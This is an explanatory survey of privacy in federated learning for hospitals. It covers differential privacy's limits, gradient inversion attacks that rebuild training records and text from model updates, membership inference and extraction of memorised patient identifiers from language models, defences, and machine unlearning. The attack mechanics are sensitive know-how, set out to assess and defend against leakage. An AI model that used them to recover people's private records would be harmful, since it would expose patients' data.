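Contributors also need to know who adds the noise. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), the server receives the exact total through secure aggregation and then adds the noise, so everyone has to trust it to do so. Alternatively, each hospital can add some of the noise before masking its contribution, so the server never sees an exact total. But if A and B cooperate, they can subtract their own noise along with their contributions. Only the noise C added itself then remains, so C should add enough to protect its patients without help.

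### Later uses and repeated uses

The insurer may adapt the hospitals' model, compress it or use its answers to train a new one. None of this weakens the guarantee, a property known as **post-processing**, and the proof is short. Call the insurer's operation f, and let T be any set of possible end products. The insurer's product falls in T exactly when the hospitals' model was in S, the set of models that f turns into members of T. The definition covers every set of models, including S, so

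Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

If the insurer's operation involves chance, the same argument works for each way the chance could turn out.

Contracts and regulators may not reach the third owner of a modified model, but the differential privacy guarantee still holds for that owner's product, even if the owner has never heard of the hospitals. Few other commitments to contributors can do this. The guarantee stops covering new versions only when someone uses the original records again. If Hospital A later fine-tunes the model on the same patients' records, the fine-tuning depends on D itself and the proof no longer applies.

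A second property, **composition**, is that privacy losses add up when the same records are used repeatedly. Suppose a patient has been to all three hospitals, and each hospital publishes its own model with a pure epsilon of 1. The hospitals draw their noise independently, so the probability of any particular trio of models is the product of three probabilities. Removing the patient's records from all three hospitals changes each probability by a factor of at most e, and the product by a factor of at most e³. The patient is therefore protected only at an epsilon of 3, and an observer's certainty can reach 95% instead of 73%.

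Much the same happens if the hospitals train one shared model and each clips the patient's contribution separately. Each hospital could truthfully tell the patient that its own epsilon is 1. To find the patients they share, the hospitals would have to compare patient lists, and doing that openly could break their promise of non-disclosure. For patients who have been to only one hospital, epsilon is still 1.

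Adding up the privacy loss from each round gives the worst-case total. Over many rounds, more refined calculations give a total that grows more slowly, in exchange for a small δ. Even so, a custodian that keeps allowing new analyses of the same records has to accept a weaker guarantee, add more noise or eventually stop.

### One record, one patient, one hospital

In all these calculations, D and D′ differ by one patient's data, so the guarantee covers one patient. A developer can choose a unit of privacy other than the patient, and that choice can matter more than epsilon. Near and Darais (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, that two guarantees with the same epsilon and δ are not comparable if their units differ. NIST issued the final version in 2025.

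Suppose a hospital stores each visit as a separate record and protects each record with a pure epsilon of 0.5. An observer who starts from even odds can become at most 62% certain that a particular visit is in the data. But a patient with 20 visits has 20 records. Removing one record changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.5, so removing all 20 changes it by a factor of at most e^10. Epsilon for the patient is therefore 10, and the observer can become up to 99.995% certain that the patient is in the data at all. Patients with the most records have the weakest protection, and they are often the sickest. Similarly, if the guarantee covers each device, an epsilon of 1 becomes 2 for someone who uses both a phone and a tablet.

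If every patient of Hospital A has an epsilon of 1, the hospital as a whole has an epsilon of 100, which is practically no protection. The developers could instead clip and hide each hospital's entire contribution. But to hide Hospital C's contribution of 360 as well as they hid one patient's contribution of 1, they would need noise with a standard deviation of 1,800 on a total of 500, and the model would learn nothing. This approach can work with thousands of phones, because no single phone contributes much to the total.

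Institutions may also want to keep secrets from one another that aren't in the data. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists participation and research strategy among them. A drug company, for example, might not want rivals to know that it has joined the training of a model for a certain disease. The timing of communication could reveal this even if the model updates don't. In a supercomputer federation cited in the paper, communication took about 33 seconds per round with few participants and 275 seconds as the number rose towards 96. Anyone who can time the rounds may be able to notice when a partner joins. Nobody has yet shown such an attack on this system, but neither secure aggregation nor ordinary differential privacy would prevent it, because their proofs don't cover timing. Kotevska and colleagues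 propose a definition of privacy for an institution's participation and acknowledge that applying it to a real consortium remains an open problem.

Differential privacy also does not protect records in storage. If a thief copies Hospital A's database, the epsilon of the hospital's published model does not limit what the thief can learn from the copy.

### When a private model prices insurance

Suppose the hospitals train the heart failure model correctly, with an epsilon of 1 for each patient, and no patient has been to more than one of them. The insurer acquires the model, and a patient of Hospital A applies for a policy. He enters his weight and blood pressure, the model rates him as high risk, and the insurer doubles his premium. Hospital A had told him that his data would serve only heart research. The guarantee still held, because the model would almost certainly have given him much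 the same rating if he had never contributed.

The standard example comes from *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011). A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of Mary, who smokes. Her premium would rise whether or not she took part in the study. Differential privacy limits the harm from her participation but not the harm from the finding. Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes it from control over what people use information for. Even with that control, analysts would still need a way to publish statistics without exposing individuals, which is the purpose of differential privacy.

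Differential privacy limits the harm a person can suffer from joining a study, but not the harm from what the study finds. Nissim and colleagues illustrate this with Gertrude, a 65-year-old who pays $1,000 a year for a $100,000 life insurance policy because her insurer puts her chance of dying within the year at 1%. A medical study then finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer doubles its estimate and raises her premium to $2,000, although she took no part in the study. If she had taken part and the insurer had seen her test results, which put her risk at 50%, it might have charged her more than $50,000. If the researchers publish only differentially private results with an epsilon of 0.01, joining the study can add at most $20 to the $2,000 premium. She still pays the extra $1,000 because of the finding about coffee drinkers.

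They also treat consent as a separate matter. In a variation on the example, Gertrude gives her data for research on heart disease, and the researchers later want to use the data to study acid reflux. They can show that her combined epsilon would be only 0.03, but they still have to ask her permission.

Promises about retention have a similar gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case Differential Privacy for End of Life Data* (2025) describes an insurer that takes differentially private snapshots of its statistics and keeps the snapshots after deleting the underlying data. The insurer can honour a promise to delete people's records and still use what it learned from them indefinitely.

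In Europe, a strong guarantee could even help the insurer by supporting the case that the model is anonymous and therefore not subject to the GDPR's purpose limits.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that none of this wrongs the contributor. Nissim and colleagues argue that people can't expect more privacy than they would have if they stayed out of a study, because they can't stop others from taking part. Preventing every such inference would also prevent useful research. An insurer can use the finding about smoking to raise Mary's premium, but the finding also gives her a reason to quit.

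That is a good answer to a complaint about confidentiality, but Hospital A's patients are complaining that the hospital broke a promise about use, which it can do without making any one patient worse off. Differential privacy measures the effect of removing one patient's data while everyone else's stays. By that measure no single patient is responsible for the insurer's model, but the patients together made it possible, and the hospital made the same promise to all of them. The harm may also fall on a group. When the insurer in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example screens its callers for depression, it can harm people who never donated a recording. Differential privacy is designed to let analysts learn about groups, so a smaller epsilon won't prevent this harm unless it makes the model useless.

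If the argument from group harm covers every use of a finding, it would also count against publishing risk factors in medical journals, since insurers can use those too. But researchers can't choose who reads a published article, whereas hospitals that control who receives a model have chosen its use when they sell it to an insurer. On this view, a promise of "heart research only" should at least stop Hospital A from selling or licensing the model for insurance pricing, even if it can't cover everything that strangers do with published results.

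A privacy proof does not enforce even this narrower promise. In *Federated Forensics*, Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) design federated learning for police forces and argue that purpose limitation requires a legal assessment. They reject the common practice of equating privacy with secure aggregation plus differential privacy. Their prototype places a server at each jurisdiction's border that can use an update locally but stop it from travelling further. In a malware classification test, it blocked every restricted update. Accuracy on the restricted categories was 93.0%, compared with 0% when participants left the restricted material out of training.

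A similar gate could keep Hospital A's updates out of a commercial model while allowing them into a model for heart research. Somebody would first have to decide which projects count as heart research, and the gate could not recall a model after its release. The gate would also be hard to combine with full secrecy. Withanage and colleagues point out that secure aggregation and differential privacy both make it harder to establish later who contributed what, and an investigator looking into a broken promise would need that information.

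## Experiments on the updates that participants exchange

Unless the hospitals add secure aggregation or differential privacy to ordinary federated averaging, the server receives each hospital's update exactly as the hospital computed it. The server can sometimes reconstruct the records used to compute an update, a technique known as **gradient inversion**. In experiments, success depends mostly on how many records the update covers and whether the server only studies the updates or also alters the model.

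### Why an update can reveal a record

A linear unit, one of the simplest parts of a neural network, multiplies each number in a record by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more parameter, the bias. For each parameter, training computes a gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes. If a hospital takes only one training step, its update is the gradient times a fixed step size, so a server that has the step size can calculate the gradient.

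The gradient for each weight is the number that the weight multiplies, times an error signal that measures how the error changes with the unit's output. The gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. For a patient whose record is (2, 5), with an error signal of 0.3, this gives

weight gradient = 0.3 × (2, 5) = (0.6, 1.5)

bias gradient = 0.3

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 5), which is the patient's record.

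A second patient has the record (4, 1) and an error signal of 0.1, which gives gradients of (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1. The hospital averages the two patients' gradients and sends (0.5, 0.8) and 0.2. The same division now gives (2.5, 4.0), which is neither patient's record. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the division returns a blend of all the records in the batch, weighted by their error signals. Here the blend is three-quarters the first patient's record and one-quarter the second's.

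Averaging over a batch therefore gives some protection, even when unintended, and much of the later research tries to undo the averaging. The protection can fail because many networks use units that output zero unless the sum they compute is positive. A record that leaves such a unit at zero adds nothing to its gradient. If only one patient's record in the batch activates the unit, the division returns that record exactly, however large the batch is.

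Zhu, Liu and Han published an influential attack in 2019 that doesn't need a convenient unit. The attacker starts with a random fake record, computes its gradient, and adjusts the fake until its gradient matches the real one. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues recovered better pictures with this approach by favouring guesses that looked like natural images.

Text was harder to reconstruct because an attacker can't gradually adjust one word into another. DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, exploits a language model's fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and the gradients of certain layers are blends of the lists for the tokens in the batch. The attacker can test whether each token in the vocabulary could be part of the blend. This works while the batch has fewer tokens than each list has numbers. Beyond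 that point, almost any token could fit.

### What a server can recover by watching

Researchers call a server "honest but curious" if it follows the agreed procedure but studies whatever it receives. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) simulated such a server for three open language models, GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B. The server knew the model and saw the average gradient from one training step. Li and Li scored the text recovered from this gradient by its overlap with the original, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

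DAGER scored 99.2 on GPT-J with one long film review per batch, but 69.3 with eight, because it had started to mix the reviews up. For example, it turned "This sequel is quite lack of choreography" into "This sequel is quite movie is lack of money". Li and Li's method assembles whole candidate sentences, then looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the gradient the server received. It scored 88.4 with eight reviews. With 16, Li and Li report 76.4 for their method and 31.6 for DAGER on a stricter measure (their paper is inconsistent about which one), and they still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

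*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two of Google's Gemma models, using passages from Wikipedia. The attacking server also had the number of texts in the batch and the length of each. With batches of eight 16-token passages, the text recovered from Gemma 3 4B scored 92.2, compared with 85.8 for DAGER. On EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that processes all the words of a text together, the recovered text scored 71.0 with eight passages and 60.3 with 16 passages.

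Their larger advance was handling imprecise gradients. DAGER accepts or rejects each token, so a small rounding error can make it reject the right ones. Kalikman and colleagues instead adjust their guesses towards the closest fit. When they stored Gemma's gradients in a common lower-precision format, DAGER's score fell to zero, while theirs fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. A developer who had tested the system with DAGER alone would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

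Sending fewer numbers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In low-rank fine-tuning, participants leave most of a model unchanged and train small added components. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, tested this on ViT-Small, an image model, where it cut the gradient values that the server sees from about 21 million to 3.5 million. The server had each picture's label and an image generator trained on similar pictures. With one small photograph per batch, an existing attack's reconstruction scored only 0.34 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, partly because the attack put pieces of the picture in the wrong places.

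In a further test, the server specified a slightly different model, with extra trainable parameters that record the position of each piece. The score rose to 0.79. Participants would have had no reason to complain about the model's performance, since its accuracy was 97.8% with the extra parameters and 97.7% without them.

Badiya and colleagues still call this server "honest but curious" because it discloses the model's design and follows the procedure. The term is generous, since the server picks the design because it leaks more. A hospital that wants to rely on the server's good behaviour also needs to know who designed the model and why.

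### When the server alters the model

A malicious server changes the model's parameters so that the updates reveal more. In the two-patient example, it could add a second unit that activates only when the first number in a record is above 3. Only the patient with (4, 1) activates it, so dividing that unit's gradients reveals (4, 1). If the server has also arranged for both units to have the same error signals, it can subtract the second unit's gradients from the first's. This leaves (0.3, 0.75) and 0.15, and the division gives the other patient's record, (2, 5), so the batch no longer protects either patient.

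Diana and colleagues did this with a thousand units, each with a different threshold, and moved the thresholds from round to round until they had isolated each record. The participant held 2,048 Californian census records and took one training step over all of them in each round. The server started with no information about the records except the range of possible values, and it recovered all 2,048 within 11 rounds.

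By the next round, the attack could also confirm that the records it had recovered were correct. This matters for tables of numbers because a person can see that a reconstructed photograph is garbled, but an invented census record looks much like a real one. After four rounds, an earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not have told them apart.

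This attack is more practical against hospitals than phones because it requires the same participant to return updates on the same records for several rounds, which phones usually don't do. The number of records is also realistic, since the three hospitals in the running example have only 1,000 patients in total.

However, Diana and colleagues assume that participants load whatever the server sends without checking it. A hospital that checked would find a thousand units with identical weights, which ordinary training would not produce. Attacks of this kind can also stop working during training. Badiya and colleagues ran a full course of training with an earlier attack that relies on planted parameters. The attack stopped recovering anything once training had changed those parameters, and the model was useless too.

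### Where the attacks weaken

The same papers also contain much evidence against the attacks' effectiveness. The table compares an easier and a harder version of each of several experiments. Scores are comparable within a row, but not between papers.

| Experiment | Easier setting | Result | Harder setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badiya and colleagues, batch size | 1 image | 0.79 | 32 images | 0.11 |
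| Badiya and colleagues, secure aggregation | 4 participants with 1 image each | 0.59 | 4 participants with 4 images each | 0.25 |
| Diana and colleagues, local training on 1,024 records in batches of 128 | 1 pass | 560 records | 5 passes | 259 records |
| Li and Li, local training on GPT-2 | 2 passes | 99.1 | 20 passes | 95.7 |
| Kalikman and colleagues, slight noise on Gemma 3 4B | 1 text | 71.1 | 8 texts | 19.4 |

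Larger batches weaken the attacks most consistently. With 32 images per batch, the reconstructions barely resemble the originals. Hospital A, with 100 patients, therefore gets less protection from averaging than Hospital C, with 600.

Secure aggregation seems to help in the same way, by making the batch larger. With four participants and one image each, the score was 0.59, close to the 0.63 that Badiya and colleagues got from a single participant with a batch of four. With four participants and four images each, it was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for a single batch of 16. The sum of updates from thousands of phones should therefore be much harder to invert than the sum from three hospitals.

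If the server alters the model, though, even a large total may not be enough. The method that Diana and colleagues use separates records within a sum. In principle it works the same way whether the records came from one hospital or three, although they did not test this. The server would recover a record without learning which hospital it came from.

The evidence is mixed on whether local training protects records. A hospital that takes many training steps before sending an update gives the server only the combined result, which should be harder to invert. In the experiments with altered models, the share of records recovered ranged from 25% to 84%, depending on the number of passes and the batch size, and some reconstructions were false. Li and Li found almost no protection, but they used small training steps and don't report how many reviews the participant held. If the model hardly changes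 during local training, many steps may reveal nearly as much as one.

The text experiments with the highest scores also used small batches. The largest batch that Kalikman and colleagues attacked contained 256 tokens, less than a page of text. They acknowledge that their signal fades as the number of tokens approaches the length of the model's internal lists of numbers. For tables, Diana and colleagues point out that the exact attacks available to a watching server require the batch to have fewer records than each record has values. Their housing dataset has 18 values per house, so such an attack would fail on a batch of 18 or more houses.

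Timing may also matter. Badiya and colleagues found that the similarity of their reconstructions fell as the model improved over a full course of training without any defence, although another measure of image quality stayed the same.

These researchers were trying to make their attacks work, so their reports of failure are credible. But none of the four attack papers tests an unaltered model, thousands of records, many local steps and secure aggregation over many participants together, which is how a careful federation would operate. The results suggest that a server observing the updates would recover little under those conditions, but they don't rule out that it could recover more.

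### What the defences cost

Adding random noise to the update is the most obvious defence. At the highest noise level that Badiya and colleagues tested, it reduced the similarity score to 0.03. Capping the size of the gradient without adding noise left the score at 0.77. Model accuracy fell as they increased the protection.

Noise may reduce accuracy less in language models. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with different amounts of noise and found that its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until the noise passed 0.01. They tested their attack only up to 0.001, where it still scored 71.1 on a single text. Noise ten times stronger might stop the attack with little loss of accuracy, but they didn't test this. They also added noise without first capping each record's influence, so their tests involve no epsilon and don't show that anyone can break a differential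 privacy guarantee.

Researchers disagree about how well noise stops DAGER. Kalikman and colleagues found that noise of 0.00001 reduced the attack's score to zero. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, reports that even noise of 0.1 fails to stop it. The two papers ran different versions of the attack, which may explain the difference. In *AEGIS*, the server also sees the gradient for the table that converts tokens into numbers. Only the rows for tokens in the batch are non-zero, which reveals those tokens, a leak that McMahan and colleagues had acknowledged. On GPT-2, this leak alone recovered text that scored 52 out of 100.

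The defence in *AEGIS* freezes the layers that DAGER relies on and adds noise to two others. Across 11 models, it cut DAGER's score from above 87 out of 100 in most cases to at most 0.5, according to the paper's text, though the tables for text-generating models show 2 to 9. It didn't make the models worse at predicting text, and GPT-2-XL improved. But these results come from a single training run for each model and dataset. The defence was much weaker against GRAB, an older kind of attack that adjusts its guesses to match the gradient. GRAB's score on Wikipedia text fell only from 53 to 46.

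In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) analyse why noise harms training. As the model approaches its best performance, the true gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so the noise keeps pushing the model away. Under simplifying assumptions, their upper limit on the lasting loss grows with the square of the noise.

Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient. If the true gradient is (3, 4), a hospital might add (−8, 6) and send (−5, 10). The server receives very different numbers, but a small training step using them reduces the error by about as much as one using the true gradient. They report a better balance between accuracy and protection on several image datasets, including chest X-rays. Their proof covers reconstruction under certain assumptions about the gradients, but does not guarantee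 differential privacy.

Lower-precision gradients stop the DAGER attack but do little against its 2026 successor. A hospital that promises confidentiality for decades therefore has good reason to prefer a mathematically proven guarantee, even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### From the laboratory to a working federation

If a server can recover even one record from an update, keeping the data on site does not guarantee non-disclosure. Hospital A can truthfully tell its patients that their records stay on its computers, but before telling them that nobody outside will learn what the records contain, it needs to know something about its batch sizes, the model, the server and the defences.

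The experiments can't show how often such leaks happen. The researchers acted as both attacker and participant, using film reviews, Wikipedia passages, census records and small photographs, and none of the attacks took place on a working federation. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many coordinators keep individual updates, how many have a reason to attack them, and how often they would succeed. The lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a server that only inspects the updates it receives leaves no trace on a hospital's machines. A recovered record may also lack a name, in which case the attacker would still have to work out whom it describes.

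A hospital can get better evidence about its own case by attacking its own updates before it joins. Because it has the original records, it can measure how much an attack recovers with the planned model and batch size. If the test recovers patients' records, the hospital has to change the plan, but a test that recovers nothing rules out only the attacks the hospital tried.

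## Experiments on what a finished model retains and whether it can be removed

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update during training, but it does not protect the finished model, which the three hospitals publish and the insurer downloads. Researchers use two kinds of attack to test what such a model reveals. With **membership inference**, they try to determine whether a given record was in the training data, and with **extraction**, they try to recover training text or records from the model. If either attack works on a patient who has withdrawn, deleting the patient's record does not undo the exposure.

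### How to score an attack

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. Suppose the heart failure model gives a patient a 96% risk, and an attacker has trained similar models for comparison. Those trained with the patient's record gave about 95%, while those trained without it gave about 80%, so the record was probably in the training data. The attacker must already have most of the record, and so learns only that the patient took part. That may be harmless if the model covers a general population, but it reveals a diagnosis if every patient in the training data had cancer.

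The usual overall score is the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Averages like this can hide serious harm. If an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, the attack is right only 50.25% of the time. It still reveals that those ten patients' data were used in training.

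False alarms matter because members are usually rare among the people an attacker cares about. An employer might have 10,000 staff, ten of whom are in a cancer clinic's training data. An attack that correctly flags eight of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else produces about 1,000 false names, and the employer can't tell which eight are right. An attack that correctly flags only three, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, produces about one false name. The second attack is far more dangerous because most of the names it produces are correct. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate, the share of members caught, at a very low false-positive rate.

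*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) tested membership inference attacks on models from a NIST contest. Four participants trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. The table shows how many of one participant's 13 training records each attack identified while wrongly flagging at most one of 103 other records. The accuracy figures come from a separate simulation of the federation.

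| Protection | Attack using the model's error alone | Attack combining eight signals | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 13 | 6 of 13 | About 93% |
| Epsilon of 200 | 0 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 80–85% |
| Epsilon of 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16–47% |

An epsilon of 10 stopped both attacks but also ruined the model, since guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The conditions favoured the attacker because the participant had few records and trained on them 100 times, and because the attacks targeted its model before averaging, which outsiders would not normally see. The rates are also very rough because there were only 13 members.

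Trade secrets face the same risk. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* tested attacks on models that predict the properties of molecules. With no false positives, the attacks identified a share of the training molecules similar to the 0.8% to 7.8% of training records that earlier work had identified for image and shopping data. A rival that already had particular molecules to check could confirm that a drug company had studied some of them.

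### The most exposed patients

A membership test needs non-members that resemble the members. If the members are chest X-rays from one hospital and the non-members come from another, an attack can score well just by recognising the X-ray machine. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked two published chest X-ray models using members and non-members from different sources, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They note that these scores are not comparable with those from standard tests, but argue that a real attacker would also face a mixture of sources.

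Their main experiment avoids the problem. They trained 200 models for each of seven clinical datasets, including mammograms, skin photographs, heart traces and emergency records, using a random half of the patients each time. Each patient's data was used to train about half of the models, so each patient served as their own control. In aggregate, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset a small group of patients was highly exposed.

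The size of that group depended on the model. For the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted the patients for whom the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95. They found none with a small network, one in 10,000 with a larger one, and one in 1,000 with a much larger type of model. When they gave that last type sharper images, the share rose to one in 10. Diagnostic accuracy also improved across these models, so a hospital can't avoid the risk by picking the most accurate one.

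Patients from small groups were often the most exposed. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the full dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and cancer patients 18% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most vulnerable 1% as in the full dataset, although the model had been trained only to estimate breast density. Knolle and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to group size, because an unusual record from a small group has fewer similar records to blend in with.

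These scores are for a well-equipped attacker who has learned from many models how confidence changes when a patient is included in training. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic information, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, instead of the full record.

Knolle and colleagues note that federated training doesn't protect against these attacks, because they need only the finished model's predictions. Differential privacy reduced the risk for all patients. At an epsilon of 1, though, the risk for some patients still exceeded the limit the guarantee implied, because the guarantee covered single records and these patients had contributed several.

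### Drawing text out of a language model

To test extraction, researchers usually give a language model the start of a training document and count how often it continues with the exact original words. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals, deliberately leaving names and dates in. The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers from the records: 2,212 ages or dates, 901 names and 79 locations. A model can sometimes produce a correct age without having memorized it, so the names are stronger evidence, though some may belong to doctors rather than patients.

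When the prompt contained 500 tokens of a record, 28% of the fine-tuned model's continuations matched the record for at least 30 tokens in a row. Before fine-tuning, 7% did, presumably because clinical notes are full of stock phrases, so the increase after fine-tuning is a better measure of memorisation than the total. With 50-token prompts, the match rate was zero before fine-tuning and 2.3% after.

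Federated fine-tuning seems to reduce memorisation but not eliminate it. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,304 real medical records into the training data of three participants. Before fine-tuning, the models reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the test passages. Most models memorised less after federated fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on one computer that held all the data, but one Llama 2 model memorised slightly more.

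Low-rank fine-tuning did not reliably protect the updates themselves, but it cut memorisation in the finished model by up to a factor of ten, with almost no loss of accuracy. Repeating records in the training data increased memorisation. In a test on pooled data, a Llama 3.2 model with the largest low-rank components reproduced half of the test passages from records that appeared ten times, but only 0.6% of those from records that appeared once. Doctors often copy text from one visit's notes to the next, so patients with long histories may be at greater risk.

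An attacker can also be one of the participants, since each receives the shared model every round. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, fine-tuned Llama models across four participants on emails from the energy company Enron. Given the first 80% of an email, the shared model completed the rest almost word for word in 0.1% to 1.6% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. Leakage increased when the attacker compared the shared model with the previous round's version. Training used each email only once, so some leakage can occur without heavy repetition.

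Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Simple Yet Effective*. They fine-tuned models on Chinese legal documents across five participants, and one participant could extract up to 56.6% of the personal details held only by another. But the documents were public, so the models may have been trained on them before the federation existed. To check this, Hu and colleagues ran the same attack before and after fine-tuning.

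| Model and prompts | Details extracted both before and after | Only after fine-tuning | Only before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1, 71,006 prompts | 1,801 | 682 | 518 |
| Qwen1, about 3 million prompts | 4,611 | 554 | 308 |
| Baichuan2, 71,006 prompts | 2,161 | 407 | 405 |

With the largest set of prompts, only 554 of the 8,870 details (about 6%) were extracted after fine-tuning but not before. Even that is probably too high, because the model's answers vary between runs. For Baichuan2, as many details disappeared after fine-tuning as appeared. The scoring was also generous, because a detail counted as extracted if any answer began with it, whoever the prompt was about. With at least a million answers requested, many names and birthdays would turn up by chance.

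Masking the personal details before training barely reduced the count, from 2,034 to 2,017. This would be expected if most of the counted details never came from the federation's training. Hu and colleagues reply that two models without Chinese legal documents in their earlier training still produced 23% and 26% of the details after one round. This answers the concern that the details came from earlier training, but chance matches could still explain part of the result.

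### Negative results and their limits

Health-record models that predict codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, rather than text, have shown much less leakage. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) ran six tests on such a model trained on records from a Boston hospital. They found no statistically significant difference between data used in training and data that was not. Given only a patient's age or other basic details, the model did little better than chance at predicting sensitive diagnoses.

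The model did better when given 50 codes from a patient's record, but a correct prediction can come from medical knowledge rather than memory of that patient. One prompt included a very low count of a certain immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case as suspicious, though falls are a plausible clue. To separate memory from knowledge, they change a detail such as the patient's age and check whether the prediction stays the same. They also recommend separate tests for patients with rare diagnoses and those over 85, who are easier to identify if anything leaks.

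Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, made the distinction more cleanly. They trained a model on 228,508 patients from the same hospital and attached a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so a model that recovers the labels must have memorised them. The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they overtrained a second model on just 1,000 patients, and it recovered the labels almost perfectly.

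Their other tests also found little. The model predicted the next 100 codes of a patient's record only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for others, and only with long prompts. When they asked it to continue the records of patients with depression, it produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the rest, so the 16.4% alone is not evidence of a leak.

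This is good evidence that these models did not memorise patients on a large scale. It can't rule out a few badly exposed patients, because most of the scores are averages. A successful attack shows that the model leaks at least that much to someone using that method, but failed attacks set no upper limit on leakage. For example, at an epsilon of 200, the soybean attack that used only the model's error found nobody, while the combined attack found four of 13.

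Experiments can therefore disprove a claim of anonymity but cannot prove it, especially under Opinion 28/2024, which covers the risk to every person in the training data. They are still useful before release. *FPLIER (2026)*, a federated method for analysing gene activity, lets each participant attack the finished model with its own records. A participant that finds too much leakage can block the release and leave the federation.

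### Models made from the model

The insurer may fine-tune the hospitals' model on its own data, but this does not reliably erase what the model memorised. Li and colleagues compared the passages that a medical language model reproduced before and after further fine-tuning. Both versions reproduced 50% to 87% of the passages that either one did, depending on the source and the length of the prompt. The passages came from clinical guidelines and research abstracts, so the experiment doesn't measure the risk to patients.

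In distillation, a company trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student can be trained without the original records. Even so, *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation (2025)* reports an attack that used only the student to identify the teacher's training records, with an AUC of up to 0.83. The risk varied considerably among the six distillation methods tested. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, found that attacks were about as accurate overall against students as against teachers, but that students gave less protection to records that had been used in training.

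In some newer systems, a teacher model has access to private records while it corrects text written by a student model. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) showed that the student can reveal which records the teacher had. The usual test, which measures the student's error on a fixed answer, often missed this leak. They found it by having the student write new text and comparing its word choices with those of similar models trained without the record.

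Synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones, could leak information in the same way. An attacker who has only the synthetic records can check whether a real patient's record is unusually close to one of them. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* tests synthetic gene-activity data with attacks of this kind. Some of these attacks also need a separate set of real records for comparison, and one of the cancer datasets was too small to set any aside. A hospital with few patients would have the same difficulty checking its own synthetic data.

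### When a patient withdraws

Suppose a patient of Hospital C withdraws a week after the hospitals publish their model, and the hospitals want to remove the influence of the patient's record from it. Removing that influence is called **machine unlearning**, and they can attempt it with exact or approximate methods.

Exact unlearning means retraining the model from the beginning without the record. In a federation, all three hospitals have to take part, because the record also affected A's and B's later updates. If Hospital A has since left the federation or deleted its data, nobody can repeat the original training. If a patient withdraws every week, the hospitals must either retrain every week or make patients wait.

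Retraining on partitions takes less computation. If Hospital C were working alone, it could split its 600 patients into six groups, train a separate model on each and combine the six models' predictions. After a withdrawal, it would retrain only one model, on the 99 patients left in that group. However, each model learns from less data and is usually less accurate. Federated averaging also undermines the method because it merges all the hospitals' updates after every round. The three hospitals could run several smaller federations in parallel and keep their models separate, but all three would still have to retrain the model that had used the patient's data.

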